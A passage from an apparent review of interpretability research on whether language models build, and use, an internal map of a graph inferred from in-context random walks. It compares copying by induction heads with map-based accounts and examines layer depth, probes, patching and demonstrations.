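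They attribute the timing to each word's individual states converging as the context grows. The limit on the states' deviation is about 2.6 times tighter after 1,400 words than after 200. The map could therefore sharpen with context even when the number of averaged occurrences stays the same.

However, the theory assumes the attention pattern rather than deriving it. More than 70% of attention fits its assumptions, but that figure combines attention to neighbours, to the same word and to the first token of the prompt, so it does not show how much the model mixes neighbours. The heads that the theory relies on also resemble induction heads, since they attend to earlier occurrences of neighbouring words. Removing the top 32 induction heads left the grid intact, which suggests that those heads, at least, are not the grid's main source.

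Yang and colleagues tested one further prediction by giving the walk a 1% chance of jumping to a random word at each step. In a long context, the model's predictions eventually contained no such jumps. They attribute this to the smoothing of irregular patterns, but copying would give the same result. A walk of 1,400 words visits a corner word about 58 times and follows each of its two links about 29 times, but jumps at random from it less than once on average. A circuit that adds up all the remembered successors would rank the two neighbours far above a word reached by a random jump.

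Yang and colleagues treat both the map and its falling energy as consequences of how attention mixes vectors. Their theory competes with Park and colleagues' explanation of where the geometry comes from. It does not require the model to use the map for its predictions, and it leaves open what effect the geometry has.

### Changing the map directly

The head ablations remove a component that may affect the map. Park and colleagues ran a preliminary version of a more direct test, which changes the map and leaves the heads intact. They took the hidden state of the last word in the walk and reset its first two or three principal components to their average values for another word, which moved it to that word's place on the map. They then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word.

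| Change to the last word's state | 4-by-4 grid | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Two components reset | 57% | 61% |
| Three components reset | 68% | 77% |
| No change | 17% | 20% |
| Random vector | 16% | 17% |

They conclude that the components have some causal role but do not fully explain the predictions. The result does show that these directions affect the predictions, but copying would explain it about as well as a map would. Moving the state of "apple" towards the average for "sand" also makes an induction head more likely to match it to "sand" and retrieve the words that followed "sand". The model would then name neighbours of the new position without using the position itself.

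jackransome deleted the map instead. Over ten prompts of 1,500 tokens, removing the three directions that captured most of it cut accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random directions left accuracy at 89.7%.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because three random directions out of 4,096 contain less than 0.1% of a typical state. The map's directions are chosen as the ones in which the words differ most, so deleting them also makes the words harder to tell apart, and an induction head must distinguish the words to find the right successors. Deleting three directions in which the words differ just as much, but which do not show the grid, would separate the effect of losing the map from the effect of making the words harder to tell apart.

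jackransome also combined this deletion with the removal of what the post calls copy heads, which appear from the reported accuracies to be previous-token heads. With the top 32 switched off, accuracy was 28%. Deleting the map's directions as well brought it down to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. jackransome concludes that the geometry is an important part of how these heads contribute to performance, though not the whole of it.

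The disagreement is partly about what "by-product" means. All accounts agree that the trace of the preceding word in a hidden state contributes to the answers, because the induction heads cannot work without it. Averaging those traces produces the grid, so damaging the grid's directions also damages the traces and lowers accuracy. For the grid itself to cause the answers, a word's position on it would have to determine what the model predicts. None of these interventions separates the effect of a word's position from the effect of the traces of earlier words.

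### Two graphs in one prompt

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that the model infers the graph's structure as well as copying. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that switched between walks on a 4-by-4 grid of words and walks on a ring of 16 words. Each 100-token stretch came from the ring with probability ρ, which they varied from 0 to 1. In one version, the grid and the ring used the same 16 words, so each word had one set of neighbours on the grid and another on the ring.

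Part of their case rests on how quickly accuracy rises. They model accuracy after *N* tokens on one graph as

*p* = *p*₀ + (*q* − *p*₀) σ(*b* + γ*N*^(1−α)),

where *p*₀ and *q* are the accuracies before and after the rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The evidence strength γ and the discount α determine how fast evidence accumulates, and *b* measures the initial bias towards the graph. They set *b* = *b*₀ − λ*C*, where *C* is the number of bits needed to list the graph's links, 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. A positive λ would mean that the model needs more evidence for a more complex graph. They found one, and argue that copying predicts a λ of about zero because induction heads treat all links alike.

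With only two graphs, however, anything that makes the grid take longer will produce a positive λ, and copying does. Half of all words on a ring repeat the word two places earlier, compared with a third on the grid. A circuit that can retrieve something only if the current word has appeared before will therefore be able to do so sooner on the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also observed that the grid took longer to learn when more of the prompt came from the ring. They consider this incompatible with simple copying, but such a prompt contains fewer steps on the grid to copy from.

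Kowalyshyn and colleagues found more interesting evidence in the hidden states. When the grid and ring graphs used the same words and each supplied half of the prompt, PCA showed the grid in some components and the ring in others, at right angles to each other. The researchers argue that copying would leave only a blend of the two.

It is unclear whether mixing in neighbours from both graphs would produce two separate maps. Sixteen averages can vary in fifteen independent directions, which is enough for both graphs. If the two arrangements are unrelated, the slow patterns of one will be nearly at right angles to those of the other, and the mixing could strengthen both sets. Applying the formula for neighbour mixing to the combined walk would test this. The right angles between the principal components are not evidence of separate maps, because principal components are always at right angles.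 The energy measurements are little help, because the ring's energy rose from 0.785 in a short context to 0.828 in a long one, when a better map should have lowered it.

### Patching and steering

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states. They built 200 pairs of prompts that ended in the same word, with one prompt from the grid and the other from the ring. In one prompt of each pair, they replaced the last token's hidden state with the state from the other, a method called activation patching. They measured how far the scores moved towards the word's neighbours in the other graph, where 0 means no change and 1 means the preference shifted completely to those neighbours.

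Replacing the state after layer 16 had an effect of 0.598, compared with 0.860 after layer 26 and 0.987 after layer 30. The high figures for the late layers are almost inevitable, because the state after layer 30 of 32 already contains most of the answer, however the model arrived at it.

To test for copying, they looked separately at links that the receiving prompt had never shown. By layer 26 the patched state favoured these links too. But that state came from a prompt that had shown them, about 58 times each if that prompt was a grid walk of 1,400 words. An induction circuit could have retrieved the neighbours in that prompt, and the patch would then have carried them into the receiving one. The result would count against copying only if the links were missing from both prompts.

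Steering avoids this problem because it does not transfer a state from one particular prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average ring state from the average grid state, using 1,000 prompts for each graph, and added the resulting vector to the last token's state in 500 new ring prompts. At five times its original size, the vector moved the preference 0.449 of the way towards the grid. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it had the opposite effect. A random vector of the same length moved the preference by 0.019, and a vector from prompts with shuffled labels moved it by −0.006.

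These controls make it very unlikely that just any large disturbance would have the same effect, and this is the study's best evidence for a signal about the graph as a whole. It does not show that the model has inferred a grid, however. The measure compares the scores of grid neighbours with those of ring neighbours, so it rises even if the vector only suppresses the ring neighbours. If the starting and target preferences are equally strong, completely removing the preference for the ring gives 0.5, which is more than the observed effect. The scores of grid neighbours that the ring prompt had not shown were much harder to raise, as one would expect if the effect came mainly from suppression.

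The evidence for the dual-mechanism account is stronger where copying cannot fully explain the results. Llama still did better than chance without its main induction heads. The clearest case is the hidden grid of Hosseini and colleagues, where the model favoured neighbouring words even when the pair had never appeared in the context. Exact recall of pairs cannot produce this result. Recall that treats words with similar neighbours as interchangeable could, but that would already be a modest kind of structure.

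### What happens when the last token is not a word of the walk?

The induction account may explain why results differed between the two prompts that Lepori and colleagues compared. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have run the head ablations on both formats. In the prefilled condition, an induction head can use the last word, "kite", as its cue and retrieve "coat", "salt" or "boat". In the instruction condition, the prompt ends with the answer marker, which has no successors in the walk. Another head would first have to bring "kite" forward to the marker, and a later head would have to search with "kite" instead of the marker.

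The previous-token heads operate within the walk in both prompts. A model could therefore produce the result that Lepori and colleagues found, an intact grid with poor answers, without ever using the grid.

But a model that relied on its map would face a similar difficulty, because it also stores the position of "kite" at "kite" and would have to move it to the marker. The gap between the prompts therefore doesn't favour copying over the map. Writing "kite" again after the answer marker in the instruction condition, so that the last token is once more a word of the walk, could help to separate the two explanations. This would restore the cue for recall but not a map made by previous-token mixing, because the new "kite" follows a marker and not one of its neighbours. If accuracy recovered, the model could evidently name neighbours from the cue without that trace of the grid in its final state.

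## Why might encoded information fail to reach the answer?

If the grid in a model's hidden states is more than a by-product of copying and could, in principle, help the model find the word two steps down from "pear", something must keep it out of the answer. Work on other tasks suggests four possible obstacles. The grid may form in layers too deep for the rest of the computation to use. It may stay at the words of the walk and never reach the tokens where the model works out its answer. The rule examples may trigger a different computation that doesn't use the walk. Or training may have taught the model to form such maps but not to use them. Several of these could be true at once, but they imply different remedies.

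### Depth: the new meaning may form too late

An attention head in layer 10 reads layer 9's representations of earlier tokens. If the grid position of "lemon" becomes clear only in layer 26, heads in lower layers still read a representation of the fruit, and only the few remaining layers can read the position. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) attributes this to the transformer's design, in which information moves up through the layers and forward through the text, but never from a higher layer back to a lower one. The paper bases its argument on other researchers' experiments.

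Some of that evidence comes from questions about facts learned in training. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer "Yoko Ono", the model must first identify John Lennon, whom the query doesn't name. They built 82,020 such queries and discarded those that a model could answer with part of the query missing. They then compared queries that the model answered correctly with queries that it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

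To find the layer at which each name appears, they used Patchscopes, which copies hidden states into a second prompt designed to make the model describe them. They also blocked attention between tokens to find the layers at which information moved. LLaMA 3 8B has 32 layers, and the averages were as follows.

| Event | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" first encodes John Lennon | 8.9 | 11.9 |
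| Information from "Imagine" first reaches "is" | 10.15 | 7.45 |
| "is" first encodes John Lennon | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| "is" first encodes Yoko Ono | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the model answers correctly, the token "Imagine" encodes Lennon by about layer 9, and this information moves to the last token about one layer later. The last token encodes Yoko Ono by about layer 14, and layers near the end turn this into a word. When the model answers wrongly, information moves from "Imagine" to the last token more than four layers before "Imagine" encodes Lennon.

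The sequence is less orderly than the averages suggest. Each average covers only the queries where the researchers detected that event, so the rows describe different sets of queries. The test for moving information was also looser for wrong answers, because any change in the generated text counted. This alone could make the movement seem earlier in those cases. In two of the six models, the intermediate name appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong than when it was correct.

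Biran and colleagues suggest that the second step fails because it happens in layers that lack the necessary knowledge. The fact that Lennon married Ono may be available only in layers that have already run. They tested this by back-patching, which copies a token's hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and reruns the layers above. Depending on the model and the token, this corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers. However, some of these corrections may be lucky, because they counted a query as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs.

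### A race between two processes

Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, studied meanings that depend on the prompt. One prompt mentions a fishing rod and a bank, then asks whether the bank is a geographical feature. Another states that the capital of Egypt has just changed its name from Cairo to Beirut, which is close to stating a new definition. They mainly tested gemma-2-9b-it, and added as many as five unrelated sentences to make the questions harder. To control for luck, they required a model to answer both a "yes" question and a "no" question correctly, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

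One proposed explanation is that the errors resemble a race condition, in which two processes run in parallel although one needs the other's result. For example, if a text mentions a bank, one process works out which kind of bank it means, while the other carries information about "bank" to the question. If the second finishes first, the question receives the wrong meaning.

The timing of the model's computation fits this account. Blocking attention to the sentence about the fishing rod lowered accuracy only when it was done in the first half of the layers. Around layer 20, the hidden state of the last token began to show which answer the model would give. When the unrelated sentences were included, Patchscopes found the correct meaning of "bank" at a later layer, which left fewer layers in which the question's tokens could get that meaning by attending to "bank".

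Back-patching "bank" improved accuracy on all three sets of questions. It worked about as well when the researchers held the copied state fixed through the layers in between, so the benefit came from the meaning arriving earlier rather than from extra processing. Random noise helped only slightly, even with many attempts per question. In some of the wrong cases, the correct meaning never appeared at any layer. The depth account doesn't explain those errors, because the model failed to encode the meaning.

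### Is the grid too deep to use?

The grid seems to form late. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was clear around layer 26 of 32 but not at layer 6. If the grid sharpens as each layer mixes in information from neighbouring words, as Yang and colleagues propose, it must be clearest in the deep layers. A later token could then read it only in the last six layers, where the model would have to locate "pear", infer the rule, apply it and choose a word. Continuing a walk is much easier because the model can predict the next word directly from the last word's own deep state.

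This is a particular concern for AWM, because Lepori and colleagues chose context lengths by how well the last and third-to-last layers encoded the topology. No attention head comes after the last layer, so a walk word's state there can affect only the prediction of the next word. The model could not use even a perfect grid in that layer to answer a later question, so the encoding may appear to have no effect partly because of where the researchers measured it.

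Other evidence suggests that a lack of remaining layers doesn't fully explain the failure. When Hosseini and colleagues gave Gemma-2-27B the walks, context changed the hidden states most clearly in layers 15 to 25, near the middle of the network. Some information about the walk therefore seems to be available with many layers still to come, although their measure doesn't show whether this includes the full layout.

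The task doesn't obviously need many layers either. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that the number of layers needed to decide whether points in a graph are connected grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. Doubling the number of words would therefore add only a fixed number of layers. They point out that the proof shows a solution exists but doesn't show that training will find it. The most severe limit they describe applies to situations that change step by step, where each update needs a deeper layer than the last. The grid, by contrast, stays the same throughout the walk, and a model can collect its links in any order.

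Back-patching would test the depth account directly. An experimenter could copy each walk word's state from layer 26 into layer 10 of the same word. If depth is the obstacle, accuracy on AWM should rise even though the information stays in the walk. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) describes a related method called Recirculation, which adds a deep state to a shallow one in a model whose weights stay fixed:

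*z*′_d = β*z*_d + α(‖*z*_d‖ / ‖*z*_s‖)*z*_s

Here *z*_d is the shallow state, *z*_s is the deep state, and α and β set how much of each to use. The fraction rescales the deep state to the length of the shallow one so that it doesn't overwhelm the lower layers just because of its size.

Written reasoning can also return information to the lower layers, because each word the model writes passes through all the layers again. This could help explain why reasoning models did better on AWM with lines. But writing also puts the information at a new place in the text, which might itself help, so the better results do not show that layer depth was the obstacle.

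### What repeated layers can and can't show

A model that repeats the same operations at several depths should have less trouble with knowledge missing from its late layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares a standard 36-layer model with two others that also apply 36 layers. One started with fewer layers, some of which were duplicated during training. The other, a looped model, applies a block of eight layers twice. All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

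Both alternatives benefited more from context than the standard model. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the model with duplicated layers scored about 7% higher on a set of mathematics word problems. Both alternatives also depended more on induction heads, and switching those heads off reduced their performance on tasks with examples more than the standard model's. Better copying could therefore explain at least part of their advantage.

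A model can solve the study's graph tracing task by copying, so a higher score would not show that a late-forming map had reached a later question. Mozer and colleagues also argue that looping makes a network deeper without giving later tokens' shallow layers access to earlier tokens' deep states. The study therefore provides only indirect evidence about the depth account. Testing the same models on the two-step rule in AWM would be more informative.

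### Place: the grid may stay in the walk

A model might form the grid early enough but never transfer it to the question. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found a similar separation in simpler tasks. Their prompts contained question-answer pairs that illustrated a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. Lepori and colleagues used the same sizes for AWM, but their models had been trained to follow instructions.

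Researchers examined the letters, colons and line breaks that marked questions and answers in every prompt. They trained a probe to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt's examples illustrated. Then they copied the hidden state of one of these tokens into the matching position of a prompt with no examples, to see whether the model would perform the task. The probe identified the task almost perfectly from every kind of formatting token. Copying the state usually worked for the colon immediately before the answer, but had almost no effect for the other tokens. The model encoded the task throughout the prompt, but seemed to put that information into a usable form only when it was about to answer.

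The usable form also had a limited scope. When a prompt combined several different tasks, the state at the colon restored only the first, and information about later tasks formed at the commas before their answers. The grid could have a similar limit, since reading the walk only requires a model to predict a neighbour of the current word, and the model may not encode that word's position in a form that other tasks can use.

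Two of the tasks required counting colours or fruits in a list of three words. The models learned these tasks from examples, but copying the colon's state restored less than half of the accuracy, even after 32 examples. Li, Campbell and colleagues suggest that such tasks may require intermediate steps that a model doesn't compress into a single token. Finding a position on a grid may also require such steps, so the final token may not encode the whole layout.

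The original state may still have been useful even if copying it failed, because later tokens in the ordinary prompt could attend to it and combine it with information from elsewhere. When the researchers copied the state of the colon after the question label to the colon before the answer, it partly restored the task, so the same information was more useful there.

The relevant evidence for AWM is that relative Dirichlet energy is higher in the rule examples than in the walk, meaning the grid is less clear there. This measure does not establish a causal effect, and it could miss a layout that the model had rewritten in a few other directions of hidden-state space.

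To test whether the information is in the wrong place, an experimenter could copy the state of "pear" from the walk to "pear" in the query, at the same layer. This should help if place is the obstacle, but do little if the information arrives too late in the layers, because the copied state would be just as deep as before. Comparing this with copying states to earlier layers within the walk would therefore help to separate the two obstacles.

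### Strategy: the question may call up a different computation

An AWM prompt combines a continuous walk with a list of separate pairs, and models may process the two differently. If the pairs trigger a different computation than the walk does, the model could fail to use the map even when it is accessible and available early enough.

Hosseini and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks when they measured how straight a path a model's successive hidden states follow. As the context of a grid walk grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, straightness and the scores of neighbouring words rose together, with a correlation of 0.99. In prompts with eight question-and-answer examples, the path straightened only in repetitive parts, such as the fixed template, and the changes didn't correlate with whether the model solved the task. They compare a language model to a Swiss Army knife, with different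 tools for different kinds of context.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares averages at only five context lengths, and both quantities rise with context. In question-and-answer prompts, one measure of geometry stops tracking success, but that doesn't identify a second mechanism. The experiments also tested walks and examples in separate prompts, so they don't show what happens to a grid when a model moves from one kind of text to the other within the same prompt.

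The evidence from AWM is mixed. Presenting the walk and the rule examples three times didn't help. The hint given to the Gemini models did help, which is what we would expect if they had been treating the pairs as unrelated to the walk. But the hint may only have helped them build the map.

An experimenter could test this account by changing the form of the question without changing the hidden states of the walk. For example, the rule examples could follow the walk as plain words, without labels or arrows. If the original format had triggered the wrong computation, accuracy should improve. However, a model might process the new pairs as ordinary steps and add false links to its map. A second test would be to switch off attention heads. If the same heads support both the walk and the rule, it would be harder to argue that the model has changed strategy.

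### Training: a correct map may lack a good way to use it

The remaining possibility is that the model has the right information in the right place but has never learned what to do with it. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, studied this in small transformers that they trained from scratch. In one task, each prompt contained examples of *x* and *y* related by

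*y* = *z*ᵀ*x*,

where *z* is a list of weights that stays the same within a prompt but changes between prompts. The formula multiplies each number in *x* by its weight and adds the results. To predict *y* for a new *x*, a model can infer *z* from the examples and then apply the formula.

The study compared a standard transformer with a version that had to summarise all the examples in a short list of numbers. The part of the network that made the prediction received only this summary and the new *x*, so it couldn't compare *x* with the examples directly. The researchers expected this restriction to improve predictions on unfamiliar inputs by forcing the network to find *z*.

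The network found *z*, and a linear probe could recover it from the summary. But when the new values of *x* came from a distribution three times as wide as in training, the restricted version did no better than the standard one, and both did much worse than before. Explicitly training the network to encode *z* correctly made little difference. Predictions improved greatly when the researchers replaced the learned prediction step with the true formula, so the network had inferred the right weights but had learned a poor way of applying them.

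For example, suppose that *z* is 2 and that all the training values of *x* lie between −1 and 1, so the correct answers lie between −2 and 2. A network might learn to multiply accurately within this range but output 2 whenever the correct answer is larger. It would be right for *x* = 1 and wrong for *x* = 3, where the correct answer is 6, although a probe would find the correct *z* both times.

The parallel with the grid is limited. The true formula did not help when the hidden variable was a complicated network, probably because the model couldn't infer the variable accurately. More importantly, the summary was the only route from the examples to the answer, and when the researchers changed it to represent another *z*, the predictions changed accordingly. The representation was therefore deployable, in the sense used for the grid, but the model used it badly.

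A language model may have a similar weakness, because it is trained to predict the next word, which rarely requires moving two places through a map that it has just inferred. This could explain why stating the coordinates helped so much. If this is the obstacle, training on many AWM problems should help even if the encoding of the walk stays the same, while moving the grid to an earlier layer or closer to the question should not. The test problems would need new topologies, because a model trained only on 4-by-4 grids could learn a shortcut for that size.

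If changing the prompt makes a model use the grid without further training, the model's weights must already contain some way of doing so, which would count against this account. The higher accuracy that Matsutani and colleagues obtained with demonstrations may therefore be evidence against it, provided that the models weren't relying on a shortcut.

### Which explanations have researchers tested on AWM?

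Most of the evidence for these accounts comes from other tasks. Lepori and colleagues speculate that targeted training, or interventions that make the new meanings available to earlier layers, might partly solve the problem.

| Obstacle | Evidence from AWM | Evidence from other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | No direct test | Back-patching in two-hop queries and questions about word meanings |
| Place | Weaker grid in the rule examples, without an intervention | Copying hidden states between question-and-answer prompts |
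| Strategy | Repeated presentations and the hint to Gemini, both indirect | Differences in geometry between walks and question-and-answer prompts |
| Training | Better results with stated coordinates, which other accounts also predict | Small transformers with a known prediction formula |

Testing each obstacle alone could give a misleading result. If the grid is both too deep and too far from the question, it may not help to move it to a shallower layer within the walk, or to move it forward to the question at the same layer. An experimenter should also try both changes at once, by copying the deep state of "pear" from the walk into a shallow layer of "pear" in the query. If only the combined change helps, both obstacles matter. If the combined change fails in a model that can solve the problem with stated coordinates, strategy and training become more likely explanations, although the lower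 layers may be unable to use a state they don't normally receive.

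## Can demonstrations in the prompt make a model use what it encodes?

A model may fail at AWM because it does not treat the rule examples as referring to the arrangement behind the walk. One remedy is to put solved problems of the same kind before the question. Lepori and colleagues came close to this with their repeated prompt, but the same words appeared in the same places each time. Matsutani and colleagues gave each solved problem its own arrangement, and accuracy rose in all nine models they tested. They argue that the solved problems lead a model to rely more on its internal map. The gain in accuracy is clear, but much of it comes from candidate elimination, and the evidence for greater reliance on the map is weaker.

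### Solved problems with new arrangements

A demonstration contains a walk, rule examples, a query word and its answer. Matsutani and colleagues print a prompt in which the demonstration and the query share several fruits but put them in different places. The demonstration pairs "pear" with "berry", but the correct answer to the query "pear" is "cucumber", so a model that copied the earlier pair would be wrong. The demonstration can show the model what kind of problem it has to solve, but not where "pear" is in the query.

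The experiment placed 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations before the same query. Each walk had 48 to 80 words, so 32 demonstrations added about 2,000 words of walks. The rule always moved a word two steps, on one of five topologies.

| Topology | Words | Rule examples per problem | Accuracy from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 square grid | 16 | 6 | 6.3% |
| 5-by-5 square grid | 25 | 10 | 4.0% |
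| 3-by-5 square grid | 15 | 3 | 6.7% |
| 4-by-4 triangle grid | 16 | 6 | 6.3% |
| 4-by-4 torus | 16 | 6 | 6.3% |

The links of a triangle grid form triangles instead of squares. A torus joins the opposite edges of a square grid, so every word has four neighbours. On a torus four words wide, moving two steps right twice leads back to the start, which may create a shortcut. A rule example that pairs A with B would then also show that B's answer is A. If the experimenters drew the six examples at random from the other 15 pairs, one of them would reveal the answer 40% of the time.

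The main tests used Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. Demonstrations raised accuracy for every model on every topology, and the gains levelled off as the number of demonstrations grew. Matsutani and colleagues plot the accuracies without listing the values. Each plotted point comes from 300 prompts, so its standard error is at most 2.9 percentage points. Results were similar for Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-4-12B and Ministral-3-8B.

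Demonstrations helped even when none of them used the query's topology. For example, a query on the 4-by-4 square grid could follow problems on the torus and the triangle grid. The models must therefore have learned something more general than how to solve problems on one topology. They could have learned to locate words from the walk and then apply the rule, or only that no two rule examples have the same output, which is true on all five topologies.

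The condition without demonstrations resembles the original AWM test but does not replicate it. Lepori and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models with unrelated words, and their walks on the square grids were 100 to 1,550 words long. The new study used base models for its main tests, fruit names as the words, and walks so short that they can leave many links unseen. The new study therefore doesn't show whether demonstrations would correct the original models' answers on long walks, where the mismatch between encoding and answers was most striking.

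### How much of the gain comes from elimination?

The six rule examples and the query word use 13 of the 16 words on the 4-by-4 grid, which rules them out as answers. In the printed demonstration, the three remaining words are "raspberry", "olive" and the answer, "apple". A model that reads 32 demonstrations of this kind can easily learn the shortcut of choosing an unused word. If it began by guessing among all 16 words and learned nothing else, its accuracy would rise from 6% to 33%.

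Matsutani and colleagues measured the effect of elimination by shuffling the query's walk and leaving the demonstrations intact. The shuffled walk contains the same words but no longer shows which of them are neighbours, so a model can still eliminate candidates but can't recover the grid. The Qwen3 models were nearly as accurate with the shuffled walk as with the original, so their answers depended very little on the arrangement that the original walk defined.

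Shuffling had a much clearer effect on the closed models, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Terra. With intact walks, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy after 32 demonstrations, far above the 33% achievable by elimination on the 4-by-4 grid. The researchers set reasoning to "low" for Gemini and "none" for the other two models, asked for a single word, and capped replies at 16 tokens, which is too few to write out lists of neighbours.

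This is the study's best evidence that demonstrations can help a model use meanings it has inferred from a walk. But it does not show that the closed models used a grid in their hidden states, which outside researchers can't inspect. A model could instead reason from "pear" through "lemon" to "cherry", as in the fruit prompt's worked solution. That method depends on the order of the walk and requires much more than copying, but it needs only a few of the grid's links.

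Across seven models on the 4-by-4 square and triangle grids, demonstrations raised the share of answers that were among the three remaining words. They also raised accuracy within that group of answers, which exceeded the 33% expected by chance. Elimination can't explain accuracy above chance. This accuracy improved modestly for Llama-3.2-3B and greatly for the closed models. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that elimination accounts for much of the gain but not all of it.

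### Which part of a demonstration matters?

Altering the demonstrations in any of three ways substantially lowered the Qwen3 models' accuracy. Accuracy fell least when the demonstrations kept the rule examples but omitted the walks, more when random words replaced the rule's outputs, and most when only the walks remained. Matsutani and colleagues infer that a demonstration needs both a walk and rule examples that match it.

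Random outputs, however, break more than the two-step rule. They also break the regularity that makes elimination work, because an output can now repeat or match an earlier input. A cleaner test would swap the correct outputs among the rule examples and the solved query in each demonstration. Each answer would still be an unused word, but the pairs would no longer follow a rule on the grid. If accuracy stayed high, the model would mainly be learning elimination from the demonstrations.

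Demonstrations may also help by making the request clearer. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* finds that, in simpler tasks, each example contributes a small "task signal". The model's overall representation of the task is approximately the sum of these signals, with clear examples contributing more than ambiguous ones. Thirty-two demonstrations could likewise strengthen a model's representation of the task without changing how it uses the map.

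### A probe that predicts neighbours

To look for changes inside the Qwen3 models, Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe to predict which words are neighbours. They averaged each word's hidden states over its occurrences in the query's walk. If *h*ᵤ and *h*ᵥ are the averages for words *u* and *v*, the predicted probability that the words are neighbours is

*p*ᵤᵥ = σ(β − ‖*W*ᵀ*h*ᵤ − *W*ᵀ*h*ᵥ‖²).

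The matrix *W* reduces each hidden state to two coordinates, the function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets the distance at which that probability falls to one half. Training adjusts *W* and β on 500 prompts, with the aim of giving neighbours nearby coordinates.

Suppose that it recovers a perfect square grid with one unit between neighbours, and that β is 1.5. Neighbours then have a squared distance of 1 and a probability of σ(1.5 − 1) = 0.62. Words diagonal to each other have a squared distance of 2 and a probability of 0.38, and words two steps apart in a straight line have a squared distance of 4 and a probability of 0.08. The torus needs four coordinates instead of two because each of its directions is a closed loop.

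The researchers score the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random pair of neighbours a higher probability than a random pair of non-neighbours. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe given random numbers instead of hidden states scores about 0.5. The table gives averages over five runs for Qwen3-4B on the 4-by-4 square grid.

| Layer | Trained and tested without demonstrations | Trained and tested with 16 | Trained without, tested with 16 |
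|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 36 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Decoding becomes slightly worse with demonstrations, while Dirichlet energy and the relative distances between the words stay nearly constant. Better encoding of the query's walk therefore doesn't explain the higher accuracy. This matters because longer walks in earlier experiments changed both the amount of evidence and the quality of the encoding.

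The scores are too low to show that the models had recovered the whole grid. The query's walk in the printed prompt visits 15 words and crosses 16 of the 22 links between them. A plain list of those 16 links would rank them above all other pairs and leave the six unseen links tied with the non-neighbours. Its AUROC would be

16/22 + ½ × 6/22 = 0.86.

Scores of 0.70 to 0.78 require knowing only which neighbours occur side by side in the walk. Because the probe uses averaged states, traces of preceding words could also produce these scores, even if no single hidden state contains a map.

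### Does the map move?

The main evidence that demonstrations change the form of the encoding is in the last column of the table. On hidden states from prompts with 16 demonstrations, a probe trained without demonstrations does worse than a probe trained on those prompts (0.66 versus 0.74 at layer 36). The change is only partial, because the probe trained without demonstrations still does much better than chance.

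Matsutani and colleagues also compare the subspaces that the probes find. Each subspace is the set of directions that *W* uses, which form a plane within the 2,560 dimensions of Qwen3-4B's hidden states. Overlap ranges from 0, when two probes' planes are at right angles, to 1, when the planes are the same.

| Layer | Overlap between 0 and 16 demonstrations | Overlap between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|
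| 4 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.19 | 0.88 |

The first 16 demonstrations change the plane greatly in the deeper layers, and the next 16 change it little. Matsutani and colleagues describe this as moving the map to a subspace from which the model can read it more effectively.

The low overlap exaggerates how far the information has moved. Even after the researchers removed the planes found in 20 rounds of probing, a new probe at layer 20 still scored 0.70 without demonstrations. Information about neighbours must therefore lie in many directions, and each probe finds the two that separate neighbours best. A modest change in the strength of these directions could change which pair a new probe finds while leaving the old pair informative. This would explain why the overlap at layer 20 falls to 0.34 while the old probe's score falls only from 0.78 to 0.71.

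Demonstrations also shift the average hidden state of all the words in the walk. Matsutani and colleagues call this shift the Shot Vector and find that it is nearly at right angles to the map. This is weak evidence for relocation, because a random direction in such a large space would make an angle of about 88 degrees with any given plane. Shifting all the words equally also leaves the distances between them unchanged, so it cannot alter the map. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that their case for relocation also depends on the probe transfers and overlaps.

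### Changes outside the walk

Lepori and colleagues found that rule examples encode the grid less well than the walk does, but that demonstrations reduce this difference. In tests on four models and three topologies, the energy of the rule examples fell as demonstrations were added, while that of the walk barely changed. With demonstrations, probes trained on the walk also recovered neighbours from the rule examples more accurately.

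If information about the grid doesn't reach the rule examples in an ordinary AWM prompt, demonstrations may partly fix this. However, the researchers made both measurements in the models' final layer, whose output later tokens can't attend to, so the improved states there could not have helped the model answer the query. The same measurements in middle layers would be more informative.

Matsutani and colleagues also examined attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. With 16 demonstrations, a larger share of the attention to the query's walk and rule examples went to the walk, especially in middle and later layers. The measure leaves out attention to the demonstrations, so this share can rise even if the walk receives less attention than before. One would expect a model that uses the map to attend more to the walk, but a model that answers by elimination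 also needs the walk, to get the list of possible answers.

### Removing the map

None of these measurements shows that the map affects the answer. To test this, Matsutani and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the hidden states of the query's walk. Each state *h* became

*h*′ = *h* − Π(*h* − *h̄*),

where *h̄* is the average over all the words and Π keeps only the part that lies in the probe's subspace. Afterwards, all the words have the same coordinates in that subspace, so those directions no longer distinguish neighbours from other words. The researchers did this at every layer, then retrained the probe and repeated the procedure, for 20 rounds in all.

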